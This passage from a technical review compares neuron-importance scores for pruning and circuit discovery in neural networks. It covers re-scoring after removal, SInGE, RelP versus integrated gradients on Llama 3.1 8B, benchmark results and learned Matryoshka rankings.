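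Re-scoring also takes far more computation with exact effects. Removing N neurons one by one, and measuring every remaining neuron each time, takes N(N + 1)/2 forward passes in addition to those of the intact network. That is 5,050 passes for 100 neurons and about 105 billion for the MLP neurons of the Llama model, which would take 33 years for a single input at 100 passes a second. First-order scores need only one forward and one backward pass per round. At the same speed, re-scoring the Llama neurons after each removal would take just under four hours, and 100 rounds would take three seconds.

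Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) tested whether bad pruning decisions come from inaccurate estimates or from interactions between neurons in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*. They trained small networks, with 100 neurons in one or two layers, to recognize handwritten digits. They ranked the neurons by the exact change in error from removing each one, and by first-order and second-order estimates of that change. They then removed the lowest-ranked neurons first, without retraining.

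All three methods failed when the neurons were ranked only once, with error beginning to rise as soon as neurons were removed. The exact ranking has no approximation error, so its failure must come from interactions between neurons. When Sharma and colleagues re-ranked the neurons after every removal, the exact method could remove almost 60% of the neurons from the one-layer network and up to 40% from the two-layer network without a major loss in performance. On the digits, the second-order estimate did consistently better than the first-order one, but both did worse than exact removal.

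Sharma and colleagues also trained networks to compute the cosine function. In one with two layers of 50 neurons, exact re-ranking removed 90% of the neurons with little or no increase in error. The first-order method's choices were reasonable up to about the 40th neuron, and the second-order method's stayed reasonable beyond the 50th. In a network with 20 neurons, several bad choices in a row by the second-order method raised the error sharply, but the error returned to nearly zero after the sixth removal. They explain that the removed neurons had learned to cancel each other out, so the error fell once the whole group was gone.

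These tests put the first-order estimate at a disadvantage. The networks had almost no error left after training, so the estimates were probably all close to zero, as Mozer and Smolensky had found with squared errors. The resulting ranking may have been mostly noise. Taking the absolute value of the estimate on each example, as later pruning methods do, might have helped.

Larger networks benefit less dramatically from re-scoring, at least when retraining follows, as it did in the 2019 tests by Molchanov and colleagues.

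### SInGE

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, combined re-scoring with integration along a path. They were concerned about neurons whose gradient is small at first but grows as the neuron fades, and they plotted several such neurons in ResNet-56, an image classifier. Instead of closing a gate on the activation, they shrink the neuron's weight vector W repeatedly by a factor μ, such as 0.9 or 0.95. The score is

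Σ_s ‖μ^s·W‖ · ‖∇F(μ^s·W)‖,

where F is the network's output, ∇F is its gradient with respect to the neuron's weights, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Each step shortens the weights by a fraction 1 − μ of their current length. Apart from this constant factor, the sum is a Riemann sum for the gradient's length along the path to zero. With μ = 0.9, the weights fall to 1% of their original length after 44 steps.

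The score differs from integrated gradients because it multiplies two lengths, which removes all signs. Their product is at least the absolute value of Σ w·∂F/∂w for a single output, so a neuron can score high even if the effects of its weights cancel, as it can with a SNIP sum. The formula also shrinks each neuron separately, which takes more computation than exact removal.

Yvinec and colleagues used five kinds of score to prune ResNet-56. Before pruning, the network had an accuracy of 93.5% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The table gives its accuracy in percent with 75%, 85% and 90% of its parameters removed.

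| Score | 75% removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight length | 42.4 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Gradient length | 77.7 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| Weight length × gradient length | 92.4 | 90.3 | 10.0 |
| Gradient length, summed over the path | 93.0 | 91.9 | 77.2 |
| Weight length × gradient length, summed over the path | 93.2 | 92.8 | 85.4 |

When gradient length alone is the score, integration raises the accuracy from 28.3% to 91.9% with 85% of the parameters removed. When the score is the product of weight length and gradient length, integration makes little difference until the pruning becomes extreme. With 90% of the parameters removed, the scores without integration leave the network at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Layer collapse can't explain these failures, because Yvinec and colleagues set the share to remove from each layer in advance and used the scores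 only to rank neurons within a layer.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. The paper says these accuracies were measured without fine-tuning, but elsewhere it reports the same 85.38% as the result of 1,000 fine-tuning steps spread over the pruning. Running those steps after pruning gave 77.2%, so the timing of fine-tuning mattered about as much as the choice between the two integrated scores. The comparison also omits exact removal and the ordinary signed product of gradient and activation.

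### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Experiments on language models often keep the highest-ranked neurons and remove all the others, which is a severe test of joint removal. Arora and colleagues did this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They scored each neuron at each token on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the k neurons with the highest scores and set the rest to their means. They then measured, on 40 new pairs,

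faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_model − M_empty),

where M is the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb form, and "empty" means that every neuron is at its mean. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. They also did the reverse and removed only the circuit, which should bring the same ratio down to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting, although it needs only one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten. The comparison used the activation-path version of integrated gradients from Marks and colleagues. With about 200 neurons, RelP's circuits came close to perfect results on both measures, while integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same quality. The advantage persisted with neurons scored on single sentences using a baseline of zero, and with removed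 neurons set to zero instead of their means.

Integrated gradients therefore ranked the neurons worse than RelP on this task, despite using ten times as many backward passes. RelP's advantage may come from its rules, which change the derivatives of several operations, as described in the previous section. Arora and colleagues did not test the unmodified gradient on the same neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that integration is useless.

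### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) includes the unmodified gradient. Its original units are attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them, all much larger than neurons. Methods rank these units, and the benchmark keeps circuits of different sizes and sets every other unit to its value on a contrasting prompt. One of its two measures averages |1 − faithfulness| over the sizes, so lower is better.

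Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark's tasks for Llama 3.1 and took the other results from the benchmark's paper. The table shows the results for connections.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
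| Activation-path integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When the benchmark ranks connections, integration beats the single gradient only on arithmetic, by 0.01. On multiple choice and the harder science questions, both integrated versions do worse. When the benchmark ranks heads and blocks instead, integration helps a little, with a mean of 0.41 compared with 0.45. The best methods differ little, but the results give no general reason to expect a better circuit from more integration steps. In earlier tests on GPT-2 by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG did better on most tasks, so whether integration helps seems to depend on the model and the task.

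### Eight scores on the same neurons

Shilov and colleagues compared eight simple scores on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to find groups of neurons that work together on many prompts, such as the six neurons for "an". For each prompt, they listed the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. They linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than chance would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of at most 128.

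A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

- Setting the group to zero changes the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero also changes them by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the group and setting the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero changes them by at most 0.2.

In the last two tests, a few neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts stay on. Coverage is the percentage of prompts that at least one group explains. A prompt can count as covered without being fully explained, since the group may account for only one layer's contribution.

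Shilov and colleagues used each score to build groups from one million prompts. They measured the coverage of up to 10,000 groups on the same 852,263 prompts. All the gradient-based scores use absolute values.

| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardized activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually comes next | 8.88% |
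| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

Leaving out the activation reduced coverage by more than a third, and leaving out the gradient reduced it by almost three quarters. The scores without a gradient did no better than shuffling neurons between the groups within each layer, which gave 2.91%. The choice of metric had a smaller effect, of about one percentage point.

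This result fits the derivation of gradient times activation, in which the effect of removing a neuron depends on both its gradient and its activation. It differs from the pruning results of Ding and colleagues, who found that activation alone did better than the product, but they fine-tuned their models after pruning. Coverage is also an indirect measure of a ranking, because it depends on the grouping algorithm as well as the scores and uses only the top five neurons in each layer.

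Shilov and colleagues also checked the ranking more directly, against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had identified by another method. These neurons carry out addition, and some also help with questions about hours, months and weekdays. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, the 40 with the highest average gradient times activation included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. A random choice of 40 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 28.

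### Learning the ranking from joint removals

Instead of estimating single effects and hoping that they combine well, one can learn a ranking by removing many neurons at once. In the method of Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, every neuron has an adjustable score s_i. Each training step draws a random number k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of neurons, and sets the gates to

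m_i = 1/(1 + e^−(s_i + c_k)).

The constant c_k makes the gates add up to k. Neurons with high scores keep most of their activation, while the activations of the others move toward their values on a contrasting prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k changes from step to step, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size.

Training starts with all scores at zero, so every gate has the same value, α = k/N. Let G_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to gate i, which is the neuron's gradient times its change in activation. Raising one score raises that neuron's gate and slightly lowers all the others, since the total must remain k. The derivative with respect to the score is therefore

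∂L/∂s_i = α(1 − α) · (G_i − Ḡ),

where Ḡ is the average of G over all neurons. Subtracting the same average from every neuron doesn't change the signed order. The first step thus ranks neurons by gradient times activation, computed in a partly switched-off network instead of the intact one.

As k varies, α moves along the path from 0 to 1, so averaging this first step over all values of k gives a form of integrated gradients in which all neurons move together. The middle of the path gets the most weight because α(1 − α) is largest there. This correspondence holds for plain gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues mostly train with Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size. For fine-grained units such as neurons, they had to weaken this rescaling.

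Later steps differ from both methods because the gates are no longer equal. Each neuron's gradient then reflects a network in which the low-ranked neurons are already mostly off. This resembles re-scoring after each removal, but neurons can also move back up the ranking.

The researchers extended the benchmark to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at each token, and trained for 5,000 steps. They used two measures:

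- The area under the faithfulness curve, which mainly reflects large circuits. A random order gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.
- Compactness, the share of examples on which the circuit still prefers the original answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. It gives small circuits much more weight.

The learned ranking had the largest area for every kind of unit, including neurons. On compactness, it was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others. Drawing small values of k more often put it ahead on compactness too, but reduced its area. Integrated gradients therefore remain competitive for finding small circuits, and the best ranking depends on how many neurons one wants to keep. The method's widely quoted lead on the benchmark's public leaderboard, 5.6 against 1.95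 for the next entry, applies to connections, not neurons.

The weaker gradient-based methods gave rankings similar to the learned one for attention heads but not for MLP blocks, which shows that they go wrong on MLP blocks. Exact removal and Expected Gradients, which samples random points on the path, gave rankings closer to the learned one.

### Scores without a direct comparison

None of these experiments compares all four families of scores on the same neurons of a language model. The eight scores that Shilov and colleagues use do not include SNIP, squared gradients or integrated gradients. Neither Arora and colleagues' neuron-circuit experiments nor *Matryoshka Attribution* tests SNIP or Fisher-style scores.

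Earlier pruning studies only partly fill this gap. Ding and colleagues compared SNIP with gradient times activation on language-model neurons, but did not test Fisher scores or integrated gradients. Kwon and colleagues pruned BERT's neurons using squared gradients, but did not compare this method with the other families on equal terms. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison of squared and unsquared scores with the measured effects of removal, but they used image classifiers.

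A fair test would use the same prompts, metric and baseline for every score, remove the same number of neurons from each layer and skip retraining. Three of the four scores would add little computation, because one backward pass per example provides gradient times activation, its square for the Fisher score, and the SNIP saliencies.
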